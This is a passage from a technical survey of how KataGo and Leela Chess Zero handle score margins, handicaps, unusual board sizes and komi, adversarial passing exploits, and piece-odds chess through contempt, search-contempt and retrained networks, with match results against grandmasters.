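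In the earlier example, White leads by 20 points and a loose move gives up 5 of them, which lowers the win rate by less than one percentage point. With c = 0.4 on a 19×19 board, the score term lowers the move's value by another 0.066, equivalent to about 3.3 percentage points of win rate. This estimate ignores uncertainty in the final score, which would reduce the effect a little. The score term also rewards a player who is 20 points behind for saving 5 points.

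The arctan curve also addresses Morandin and colleagues' objection that averaging scores can favour a gamble over a safe win. With x₀ = 0, KataGo's formula gives their gamble for a 100-point win a value of about −0.82 and the certain half-point win about 1.01, because the curve flattens for large margins and the win itself counts for more.

The score term is part of the search, but the policy learns from the search's visit shares, so the raw network should also learn to protect points in decided games. Training includes many such positions because the program plays on even when one side's winning chances have been below 5% for five turns in a row, although it then searches less and records fewer positions.

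When the exact score matters, even this may not be enough. Wu trained one network on a famous Go problem from the 1700s whose solution is the move with the best score. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the training games started from positions in the problem, with komi set to the network's current estimate of a fair value, so that every point could decide the game. SAI's branched training games use the same idea.

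Changing the komi can also shift the score estimate by more than the change itself, because the estimate forecasts how a game played to win would end. In the forum thread *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming*, Yakago reported that an early KataGo put White 1.2 points ahead on an empty board at 7.5 komi. Removing the komi should then leave Black 6.3 points ahead, but another user, bernds, got 9.1. A third user suggested that without komi White has to take risks to win, and loses by more when they fail.

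### Handicap settings

In a handicap game, White's best move depends on how likely Black is to make mistakes, as well as on the komi. *KataGo new run*, by lightvector, explains how a later KataGo training run addressed this. In a small share of the training games, one side searches more than the other but starts with a disadvantage in stones or komi. A new input marks whether the player to move is the stronger or the weaker side. The weaker side still tries to play its best moves.

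In a real handicap game, the search marks White as stronger at positions where White is to move and Black as weaker where Black is to move. Both sides get the usual amount of search. Only the network's outputs change, which steers the search toward positions that a strong player would win against a weaker one. The policy is one of those outputs, so the setting also affects the raw network without search. Leela's draw score, by comparison, doesn't change the policy.

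The new version stopped opening high-handicap games by invading all four corners, although it still tended to play those invasions in even games. lightvector guessed that they settle the position too quickly and make the game easier for a weaker opponent. The corner invasion looks like a good candidate for an outdated move, since it works between equals but not when White needs complications. Nobody in the thread measured how many more games the new style won.

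The "weaker" player in training is still KataGo with less search, and lightvector rates it well above most amateurs. The network learns what troubles that player, which may differ from what troubles a human. The early networks also had little training at high handicaps. Three free moves amount to roughly a four-stone handicap, and a reader of Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, a page that uses KataGo to value handicap stones, doubted that KataGo had much training at five stones or more.

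### Strength of the policy alone

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a 2022 KataGo network without search in two ways. First, they used rankings on the KGS server, where bots running a slightly older version without search were among the top 100 players, close to people ranked in Europe's top 100. Second, they started from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against top professionals and worked down through a chain of matches between programs.

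| Search | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2738 |
| 8 playouts per move | 3063 |
| 512 playouts per move | 4500 |

The best human had a rating of 3845 on the same scale, and 2738 is about the level of a weak professional. The figures are approximate because the chain of matches behind them is long, and they apply only to ordinary 19×19 games. Comparable ratings for the raw policy on other boards or at unusual komi do not seem to exist.

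### Fair komi by board size

lightvector, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, used one 40-block network to estimate Black's chances on every square board from 7×7 to 19×19. The searches ran to tens or hundreds of thousands of playouts. The last column shows Black's win rate under Japanese rules when the komi is half a point below the fairest value, at that value, and half a point above it.

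| Board | Fairest komi, Japanese rules | Fairest komi, Chinese rules | Black's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8 | 9 | 99% / 50% / 3% |
| 9×9 | 6 | 7 | 70% / 48% / 26% |
| 13×13 | 6 | 7 | 59% / 52% / 45% |
| 19×19 | 6.5 | 7 | 52% / 49% / 45% |

Half a point matters less as the board grows, because longer games leave more room for mistakes. The change is smooth on the larger boards. lightvector takes this as evidence that KataGo plays about equally well on all of them, since half a point should have mattered less on the less common sizes if it played much worse there. lightvector guesses that boards of 13×13 and up share over 95% of what the network has to know.

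The smaller boards allow a partial check. KataGo's later opening books, which store very deep searches, also put Black 7 points ahead on 9×9 under area scoring, according to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*. The books support a komi of 8 on 7×7 under Japanese rules. But these searches use KataGo networks too, so they could contain the same mistakes as the networks' own estimates.

A network can lose this range of skills if it is then trained on a narrower set of positions. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists one that trained for a few months only on 9×9 positions. It is among the strongest networks on that board, but the page warns that it will have lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

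### Boards and komi beyond the training range

KataGo's networks had never trained on boards above 19×19, and in *A new run of KataGo released*, lightvector expected them to play "very poorly" on larger boards. A later version of the program accepted boards up to 29×29, and the same networks played surprisingly well. According to KataGo's release notes, their score estimates would still be noisier on these boards, and they might have trouble with the life and death of very large groups.

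Friday9i, a volunteer who spent more than a year training a KataGo network on large boards, gives the most detailed account in the thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*. The standard network was strong up to 25×25. Between 25×25 and 30×30, it occasionally passed too early or played pointless moves on the edge. Errors became frequent between 30×30 and 40×40, and beyond that the network needed almost constant supervision because it made major mistakes or stopped playing.

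| Board | Elo lead of the retrained network over a standard one |
|---|---|
| 19×19 | about 25 |
| 25×25 | about 200 |
| 29×29 | about 600 |

Both networks searched 1,000 visits per move, and this search did not make up for the unfamiliar board size. Friday9i attributes the gain on 19×19 to a training setting, but the rest of the lead grows with board size.

The standard network played quite well on a 7×50 board, despite its 50-point side. That board has 350 points, fewer than the 361 of a 19×19 board, so total area may matter more than side length. The pooling multiplier in the 2020 design, (b − 14)/10, may explain the errors on large boards. It never exceeded 0.5 in training, but it would be 2.6 on a 40×40 board. Nobody has tested this explanation.

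There is less evidence on extreme komi. If the same cut-off applied to the wider distribution, training covered komi from about −23 to 37, or −1.5 to 2.5 after division by 15. lightvector notes that the data become scarce toward the extremes. In "kill-all" Go, Black starts with 17 to 20 stones or more and tries to keep White from making a living group anywhere. That goal would require a komi near 360, or an input of 24 after the same division. The developer hzyhhzy retrained a network for this game and changed how the program encodes it. The komi suggested on KataGo's page for running that network in the ordinary program is 20. There seems to be no published test of how a standard network plays at such extreme komi.

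### Endgames against an exact solver

*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a solver that plays certain Go endgames perfectly. The solver needs positions in which safe stones separate the unfinished areas. It works out the value of each area and then finds the best order of moves. The test positions include 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go and a modified version of each with clearer boundaries. White can win each of the original problems by exactly half a point. The test also includes 126 positions from perfect play in nine of the problems and 371 positions derived from another problem.

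| Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| 22 modified problems | 36% | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect play | 78% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 derived positions | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The figures are the share of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move. The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. When the strong network played against the solver with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games from the third set.

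The strong network's success rate first rose and then fell as Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one problem it found a winning move at around 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more visits. In another, which KataGo never solved, nearly all the visits after 25,600 went to a losing move that the policy had initially rated low.

In the problem where it switched, the value network gave winning and losing moves similarly high win rates, so extra visits could not separate them reliably. Haque and colleagues found the same kind of misdirected search in Leela's endgames, though it mostly disappeared with enough simulations. Husna and Müller observed that KataGo struggles with long corridors of similar value and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. These look like ordinary mistakes, because the rules are the usual ones and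 a half-point win is still a win, but the positions are artificial and may be unlike anything in self-play.

The researchers also tested whether KataGo chose the move with the largest local gain in positions where one such move was clearly best. In the positions that came from perfect play, the strong network without search found a winning move 92.6% of the time but the move with the largest gain only 82.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo plays for any win. This loses no points against a perfect opponent, because every winning move in these positions keeps the same half-point margin.

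### Passing too early

A more serious failure involves the end of the game. Wang and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor rules, which suit computers because players don't have to agree on which stones are dead. Every stone on the board counts, and an empty area scores for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. KataGo's version first removes the opponent's stones from areas that the surrounding player could hold even while passing every turn.

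The researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent secures one corner and scatters stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes without capturing them, the opponent passes too, and the game ends. The opponent scores its corner, while the scattered stones cancel much of KataGo's territory.

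Playing without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a separate sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated its winning chance at above 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. Human amateurs beat the same opponent easily.

Simpler attacks also worked. An opponent that played random moves around the edge won 45% of its games as White, and one that chose all its moves at random won every game against an earlier KataGo network without search. A little search mostly solves the problem, because two passes end the game and the program can then count the score exactly. The trained opponent could not exploit KataGo when it used 32 or more visits.

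Some people attribute these losses to a mismatch of rules. Humans agree on the dead stones and remove them before counting the score, so a human in KataGo's place might also pass and would win. On this view, KataGo passed because it had learned to pass like a human or had settings that made it do so.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off the optional settings for human-like passing. KataGo was playing under rules it had trained on, and it received those rules as input. They add that no other combination of rules was more common in training. Wu estimates that these rules covered a few percent of the training data, or up to 10–20% ignoring minor differences in the ko and self-capture rules. Wu also independently confirmed the weakness.

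The reply is convincing on the main point, since KataGo lost under the rules it had been given. But the objection may help explain the error. Under territory scoring, a move spent capturing stones that are already dead usually costs a point, so passing with them on the board is correct. A network that gives too little weight to the scoring input could make the same pass under area scoring, where it can be a mistake. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the error arises because the positions are very unlike those in self-play. Changing only the scoring input in these positions and comparing the probability of a pass would help to separate the two explanations, but they do not report such a test.

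One direct fix forbids KataGo to pass while it has legal moves outside territory that is completely safe. With this fix, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the passing attack. But the fix caused a problem in seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one position the unmodified program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified one had to play and would lose by 25.5.

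Training a new opponent against the modified KataGo produced an attack that does not depend on passing. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures that group, so a disagreement about counting dead stones cannot explain the losses. The new opponent won 95.7% of its games against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% against the unmodified program with ten million.

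## Standard Leela networks playing a piece down

Chess has no komi to make up for a handicap. When Leela starts a game without a knight, only the empty square in its input distinguishes the game from an ordinary one, whereas KataGo's later networks receive an input that marks the stronger and weaker sides. The rules and scoring stay the same, but a player who starts a knight down loses against good play. The stronger player, who gave up the knight, can therefore win only if the opponent makes mistakes, and has to choose moves that make mistakes likely.

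Leela's standard networks had little chance to learn how to play a piece down against a weaker opponent. They trained on games Leela played against itself, between equal players from roughly level positions. The side that falls a knight behind in those games nearly always loses, so the value network rates almost every position in an odds game as lost. Suppose White is a knight down and can either exchange queens or keep them on for a dubious attack. Against an equal opponent, White loses about 95% of the time either way. Against a human with three minutes on the clock, the exchange still loses, but the attack may often win. The training games include no such opponents, so the labels hardly distinguish the two moves. If the network has learned to exchange queens in similar positions, it will probably do so here.

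In the TalkChess thread *Search Question*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller describes the extreme case of an engine that knows the true result of every position. It would never blunder, but it would put no pressure on its opponent, because it would choose at random among the moves that keep the result. In a lost position every legal move keeps the result, so it would play at random.

The Lichess blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares odds play with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time leaves the opponent nothing to exploit, but it also gains nothing against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent, at the risk that they notice. Self-play pushes a network toward play that can't be exploited, but odds games reward exploiting the opponent.

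As in must-win games, how much a move hurts a player's chances depends on the opponent. Exchanging queens does not worsen White's result against perfect play, but it may greatly reduce White's chances against a grandmaster who is short of time.

### Missing bishops and weak pawns

The clearest sign of outdated moves comes from games without bishops. When the Leela team announced contempt in 2023, it reported reasonable play when giving odds of up to a rook and a knight, but poor play without bishops. The team later wrote that the networks neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses, as if the bishops were still there.

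A bishop starts behind its own pawns and cannot move until one of them does, while a knight can jump over them. Many opening pawn moves are good largely because they let a bishop out. They also have a cost, since a pawn can never move back to guard the squares it has left. Three common moves lose much of their point without the bishop:

- **Pawn to g3, without the bishop from f1.** As in the earlier example, this leaves f3 and h3 weak. Black's queen and light-squared bishop can settle on those squares, and the long diagonal from a8 leads straight to White's rook on h1.
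- **Pawn to b3, without the bishop from c1.** The same problem arises on the other side of the board, where a3 and c3 lose their pawn cover.
- **Pawn to e3, without the bishop from f1.** This normally frees the f1 bishop at the price of shutting in the other one. Without the f1 bishop, White blocks its only remaining bishop and frees little except the queen.

Each bishop stays on squares of one colour, so a player who has lost the light-squared bishop usually does better to put pawns on light squares, which the other bishop cannot guard. All three moves do the opposite. Black gave up nothing in exchange for the missing bishop, so Black still has the bishop that can use the weakened squares.

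A rook and a knight together are worth much more than a bishop, so the size of the handicap does not explain why the networks played worse without bishops. Removing a knight also makes fewer pawn moves pointless than removing a bishop does. This fits the idea that the networks kept making pawn moves that no longer had a purpose, although the Leela team published no games or counts to support its impression.

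These networks also used search, but a weak square may not cause any harm for 20 moves. The search usually doesn't reach that far ahead, so it cannot correct a value network that fails to account for the weakness.

The developers initially avoided the problem by choosing networks that did well in selected odds positions and by having their bot for arbitrary odds accept only positions with both bishops or neither. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the bots, explained in the TalkChess thread *LeelaPieceOdds* that removing one bishop distorts play by leaving the squares of one colour weak. After an upgrade in July 2025, *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) listed single-bishop odds among the handicaps that the bot could now play.

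### Contempt

Contempt was the first general repair for odds games. It changes the value network's estimates to what they might be if Leela were playing a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* defines the main setting as a simulated Elo advantage. The calculation for each position has four steps:

1. The network estimates the probabilities of a win, draw and loss between equal players, W, D and L.
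2. The program converts them into two numbers, an advantage μ and a spread s, using

   W = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − μ) / s)) and L = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + μ) / s))

3. It adjusts s to the assumed playing strength, because weaker players make more mistakes and draw less often. It also raises μ by an amount proportional to s² that grows with the assumed rating gap.
4. It calculates new values of W, D and L from the adjusted numbers, and the search uses these in place of the network's own.

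An advantage of μ = 1 means a 50% chance of winning, which is roughly what a missing centre pawn gives the opponent. The spread s is large when a position could easily go either way. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, gives s² directly in terms of the win and loss probabilities:

s² = (2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)])²

The blog ChessEngineLab uses the same probabilities to score how sharp a position is. Contempt therefore helps sharp positions more than quiet ones.

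The formulas also show how poor a standard network's predicted chances are in an odds game. At the start of an ordinary game, recent Leela networks predict about 58% draws, which corresponds to s = 0.75. If a missing knight is about three times as large a disadvantage for White as a missing centre pawn and s stays the same, the formulas give White a 0.5% chance of winning, a 6% chance of drawing and a 93% chance of losing.

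In the next example the probabilities are invented, the adjustment for playing strength is left out, and the shift in μ is 2s².

| White's choice | Win / draw / loss, equal players | W − L | Win / draw / loss, with contempt | W − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | 0.1% / 5% / 94.9% | −0.948 | 0.3% / 12.5% / 87.2% | −0.87 |
| Attack | 1% / 3% / 96% | −0.950 | 14.5% / 26.7% / 58.8% | −0.44 |

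Without contempt, the exchange scores only 0.002 higher than the attack, less than the network's likely error. With contempt, the attack scores about 0.43 higher. The network already estimated that the attack had ten times the exchange's winning chances, and contempt makes that difference affect the choice of move.

The Leela team changed the settings several times. The match settings in the last row were still provisional when Naphthalin, the Leela developer who proposed using contempt for odds games, announced them in *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024).

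| Knight-odds configuration | Leela's assumed rating | Assumed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion published with version 0.30 | 2700 | 250 |
| First LeelaKnightOdds bot on Lichess | 3300 | 500 |
| Revised bot, early 2024 | 3300 | 450 |
| Match against David Navara, March 2024 | 3200 | 200 |

The advantages in the table are not directly comparable. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, after a discussion with the developer responsible, explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that the same advantage has a stronger effect at lower assumed ratings. Sadler also reports a bug that roughly doubled contempt at assumed ratings below 2800. If the bug affected the first configuration, the advantage of 250 would have acted like one of about 500.

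The Leela Chess Zero developers reported that the best contempt settings for rook or queen odds were close to those for knight odds. They inferred that contempt mainly served to produce a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, however many pieces were missing.

Like Leela's draw score, contempt does not change the policy network, so it too needs about 10,000 nodes per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, the first bot ran at about 25,000 nodes per second, so it reached that number in less than half a second. A raw policy network plays the same move at any contempt setting, but a search-free player that evaluates the position after every legal move could use the adjusted estimates. In the example, it would switch from the exchange to the attack.

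### The match against Navara

Leela with contempt did very well at knight odds against ordinary opponents on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* covers roughly its first 1,800 games. The bot performed at a FIDE rating of about 2630 in rapid and 2700 in blitz. With one minute per player and a one-second increment, it won 178 of about 180 games against strong opponents and drew the other two. The developers expected it to do better at faster speeds because extra time helps the weaker player more. They warned that few of its opponents were rated above 2500.

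Leela's first test against an elite player was on 30 March 2024, against David Navara, the top-ranked Czech grandmaster, who had a blitz rating of 2688. Leela played White in all ten games, alternately without its b1 knight and its g1 knight. It ran on four high-end graphics cards with BT4, the standard network whose search-free play was described earlier. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) confirms that this was a regular network with contempt.

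*GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) reports that Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against Leela. He won the first two games easily with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move, then volunteered to play faster to give Leela a better chance. Leela scored all its points in these faster games. Navara lost one game on time, in a position that had already turned in Leela's favour, and one of the draws came from a stalemate trick.

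Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games and settled on five rules:

- keep the king safe
- exchange queens when possible
- keep the position simple and quiet
- avoid creating weaknesses
- watch the clock

These rules steer the game toward positions where contempt has the least effect. The spread s is small in a quiet position without queens, so even a large assumed advantage hardly changes the estimate. This is consistent with Sadler's notes, in which Leela lost when Navara kept control of the position and scored when the position stayed unsettled and time ran short.

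Leela did not always avoid exchanges. Sadler shows a game from the bot's ordinary play on Lichess in which it traded its pieces for the opponent's most active ones, then used its pawns to restrict those that remained. This suggests that contempt did more than penalize trades, although a single game shows only that such exchanges occur.

Leela's 30% score corresponds to a performance of about 2540, well below the earlier blitz estimate of 2700. Ten games leave a wide margin of error, and Navara had prepared specifically for this opponent. Komodo, a more traditional engine, had lost all four of its recent knight-odds matches against grandmasters rated well below Navara. Those games used 15 minutes per player with a ten-second increment, so the results can't separate the effect of contempt on Leela's improvement over Komodo from that of the different time control.

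Later in 2024, the developers replaced the standard networks in their bots with ones fine-tuned on odds games (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). By March 2026, a bot that gave up its queen for a knight was beating most of the grandmasters who tried it in blitz, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

### Why more search made play worse

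More search normally makes an engine stronger, but in odds games Leela improved only up to a point and then got weaker, so the operators had to limit its search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives the limits as around 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

The decline occurs because tree search values a move by averaging over the visits that follow it. The opponent's mistakes raise this average at first, but they count for less as visits shift to the best reply. Muller points out that a short search therefore tends to set traps, especially when the refutation is hard to find, and that this tendency fades with more search.

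Suppose Leela can play a quiet move worth −0.80 or set a trap. After the trap, a natural-looking capture would give Leela +0.60, but another reply refutes it and leaves Leela at −0.90. If 28 visits have gone to the opponent's replies, 21 to the capture and 7 to the refutation, the average is

(21 × 0.60 − 7 × 0.90) / 28 = +0.225

At this stage the trap looks far better than the quiet move. If every further visit goes to the refutation, the trap's average value falls below −0.80 after about 315 visits, and Leela chooses the quiet move. That choice is correct against an opponent who finds the refutation, but against a human who would usually make the capture, the longer search has replaced a good practical choice with a bad one.

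Contempt only partly removes this effect. It raises Leela's evaluation of the positions at the end of each line, but the search still shifts visits toward the opponent's best replies. A standard network with contempt therefore needed enough nodes to overcome its policy, but adding nodes also made the search depend more on the opponent replying perfectly.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

Search-contempt, which Joshi introduced, changes how the search treats the opponent's turns. When Leela is to move in the tree, the usual formula picks the next move to examine. When the opponent is to move, the formula works as usual until that position has received a fixed number of visits, N_scl. The program then freezes the visit counts and picks each later reply at random in proportion to them:

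P(reply a) = N_frozen(a) / N_scl

With N_scl = 28 in the example, the search would keep choosing the capture 75% of the time and the refutation 25% of the time. More visits make the values of the two replies more accurate and help Leela find better follow-ups, but they no longer make the simulated opponent stronger. An infinite N_scl gives ordinary search.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

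| Nodes per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Between 800 and 20,000 nodes, ordinary search lost almost all of its earlier gain, while search-contempt kept improving and its lead grew from 13 percentage points to 56. Joshi does not identify the opponent or report the number of games, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

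The network behind this table was probably not a standard one. Joshi's paper does not name it, but the instructions for the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, use a network trained for queen odds, with N_scl set to 28. They also describe the decline with more nodes as a problem of the specialised odds network. They use a standard network only for Joshi's self-play tests in normal chess. If the table comes from the specialised network, retraining alone had not solved the problem, because the search still assumed good replies, and with enough visits that assumption outweighed what the network had learned about weaker opponents.

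The developers added search-contempt to their bots in February 2025. Kaufman's *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (2025) explained that Leela could now analyse more deeply without getting worse results from seeing too many good replies. Joshi puts the gain against humans online at about 150 Elo.

The simulated opponent is still Leela with a short search, so its mistakes may differ from a human's. For example, in a normal chess position that Joshi gives, with N_scl = 5, the search advanced a pawn to d6 because the raw network rated the next position as level, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. A fuller analysis gave −0.82, which means White was losing. Joshi considers such choices useful in training because they lead the program into positions that its network misjudges, which helps to correct the network.

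The same behaviour could be a disadvantage against a person. If a network doesn't account for the weak squares left by a missing bishop, it may not account for them when choosing the opponent's first replies either. Freezing those replies would leave out the moves that exploit the weak squares, although a human might find them easily. Nobody has published a test of search-contempt on a standard network without a bishop.

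In Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developer lucario6607 describes a related weakness, in which assuming very weak replies throughout caused blunders. A newer version therefore divides the nodes between ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies, which takes a growing share as the search continues. lucario6607 wrote in December 2025 that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops setting traps.

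## Retraining Leela for piece odds against humans

Contempt and search-contempt change how Leela's search uses a network without changing the network itself. In 2024 the developers also began retraining the network on games in which one side started a piece down. Retraining changes the policy's move probabilities, so even the first evaluation in a search can suit a player who needs the opponent to make mistakes.

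### Games between unequal players

The developers made the first odds network by fine-tuning one that already played ordinary chess very well. According to Marcogio9, Leela used contempt in the training games and gave knight odds to an engine that imitates strong human play.

According to Kaufman's thread on the bots' millionth game, training each odds network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Kaufman estimates that training from scratch would take millions, though it might eventually produce a stronger network. The first opponents were existing networks such as Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, which learned to play like humans from human games. The team later made its own opponents.

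The two players never switch colours in these games. Usually White gives the odds and Black imitates a human. lucario6607, who generated many of the games, explains that the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that humans are likely to miss.

The developers' public accounts do not describe the training labels. If they kept Leela's usual labels, the value network learned how often a strong player who is a piece down beats a human-like opponent, whereas a standard network learns how often a player beats an equal.

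Contempt does not account for how hard a position is for humans, because it makes the same adjustment to any two positions with the same original win, draw and loss probabilities. Suppose White can choose between two attacks, each with a 1% chance of winning and a 3% chance of drawing between equal players. One fails to an obvious recapture, and the other fails only to a quiet king move that few humans would find. Contempt rates them equally. A network trained against human-like opponents can rate the second attack higher, because that attack won more of its training games.

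### Playing with several pieces missing

Leela Chess Zero reports that the bots no longer needed contempt once they had an odds network. They also found reasonable moves with fewer nodes, so one graphics card could play more games at once. In January 2025 the queen-odds bot searched only 800 nodes per move, while contempt needs 10,000 to overcome a standard policy. From mid-November 2024 to late January 2025, that bot won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 as White against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, who had one minute for the whole game.

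The biggest improvement was in games with several pieces missing, where standard networks had played worst. The LeelaPieceOdds bot could now offer handicaps from a single knight up to a queen and both rooks. At first the developers removed no pawns, because a missing pawn changes the opening and may speed up Leela's development. When they removed only one rook, they chose the queen-side one so that Leela could still castle on the king side. By July 2025 the bot also accepted games without the king-side rook, and games without both the queen-side rook and the f-pawn.

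Further networks followed, most of them by volunteers known only by their online names:

| Handicap | Network | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, bishop or rook | Marcus87's combined network, late 2024 | Still the best for these handicaps in December 2025 |
| Queen | Noah's network, November 2024 | – |
| Several pieces, but not the queen | A rook-odds network by lucario6607 and naca fox, July 2025 | About 100 Elo stronger than the queen-odds network it replaced |
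| Queen | A new network by the same two, July 2025 | Probably slightly stronger |
| Queen | A network based on BT4, December 2025 | About 50 Elo stronger against bots |

Nobody seems to have published the strength of any of these networks without search. The 800-node results suggest that the queen-odds policy is good, but 800 nodes is still a real search.

### Results against strong players

The table gives Leela's results in games where the human had the stated time. A time control of 15+10 gives each player 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

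| Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Leela's wins / draws / losses | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 14 / 2 / 2 | 15 of 18 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 for ten games, others for four | 6 / 7 / 1 | 9.5 of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 3.5 of 8 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8 / 1 / 0 | 8.5 of 9 |
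| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7 / 5 / 2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 18 / 8 / 5 | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | – | 14 of 34 |

The Lenderman match was unofficial. Marcogio9 compares it with three knight-odds matches that Komodo Dragon played against grandmasters, and considers those the best earlier result at that time control. Komodo won 3 of those games, drew 8 and lost 10.

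Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played the first knight-odds exhibition match against Leela at a classical time control. Leela's developers limited it to 20,000 nodes, so it moved in about a second. Benjamin won the first two games, and after the first day the developers raised the limit to 30,000. Leela then won one game and drew the other four, according to scores posted in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, which includes Blass (2025).

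The rook-odds event in Jerusalem was the strictest test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws and that the setting ruled out cheating. The players had an average rating of 2166, and Leela's performance rating was 2321, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Twelve of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23. Young players are often stronger than their official ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

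All five humans who won at rook odds scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some who lost scored 90–92%.

The queen-for-knight challenge in 2026 offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games. Each player initially had three minutes per game. After 300 games, with Leela scoring over 86% against the strong players, the Leela Chess Zero project added one second per move. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, had a losing record on the first day but later won the prize. The next best challenger, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

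A similar challenge at two-knight odds opened on 21 March 2026. Its result does not seem to be public.

### Network, search, hardware and time

The best evidence for the effect of retraining comes from comparing Leela's matches against Navara and Liang, two grandmasters with almost identical ratings. At 3+2, the standard network scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara, and the retrained network scored 8 out of 10 against Liang. These scores correspond to playing about 190 Elo points below Navara and 240 above Liang, an improvement of some 430 points. This figure is very rough because it rests on only 16 games.

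Search-contempt cannot explain this gain, because the bots did not use it until February 2025. Better hardware is also unlikely to explain it, since Leela had four high-end graphics cards against Navara. But Navara had prepared specifically for the bot, and the developers had improved its opening play, so retraining may not explain the whole gain.

Later progress at knight and rook odds came mostly from sources other than retraining. The combined network did not change between the end of 2024 and the Jerusalem event. Joshi's figure of 150 Elo for search-contempt therefore gives some idea of how much the same network can gain from a better search. The developers also let the bot search more nodes once it was no longer objectively losing.

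Faster hardware matters less than it would in ordinary chess. If the search stops at 20,000 nodes, a faster graphics card reaches that limit sooner but usually doesn't improve the move. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman nevertheless names a hardware upgrade as one factor in Nakamura's defeat at rook odds. He could be right if the search-contempt version was by then using the extra speed to examine more nodes.

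The human's thinking time has a much larger effect. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem result with 59 games at rook odds, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela's performance rating in those games was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The players and their motivation also differed, but Kaufman usually estimates the difference between human blitz and classical play alone at about 500 points.

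Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, questioned the blitz results, arguing that people make too many simple oversights at such speeds, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes per player. Kaufman agreed that the bot would perform several hundred points worse at long time controls, but replied that titled players rarely accept long matches for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

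### A rook-odds network without its queen

In July 2025 the developers tried their new rook-odds network in the queen-odds bot. The network was doing very well with two knights missing and had scored well against engines at queen odds, but weak players who had never beaten the bot began to win. Kaufman called the attempt a disaster, and the team soon restored the old network.

One regular opponent said that the replacement readily accepted exchanges, which the normal bot avoided "at all costs". The replacement's willingness to exchange could be an outdated preference. A player who is a rook down but still has a queen can often exchange a few minor pieces and keep attacking, but without the queen, the same exchanges may leave too little to attack with.

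The evidence is weak because the player described the exchanges only after Kaufman had revealed the change. Kaufman did not know why the network did well against bots and badly against humans. Rook-odds networks do not always fail without a queen. The queen-for-knight bot also used a rook-odds network, though it may have been a different one, and its opponents were missing a knight.

The models that imitate human players may be part of the problem. They were trained on ordinary games between people, so they may not have learned that a player who is a queen ahead should exchange pieces whenever possible. If so, an odds network can allow exchanges in training or testing without hurting its results, while real humans exchange at once. Nobody has tested this explanation.

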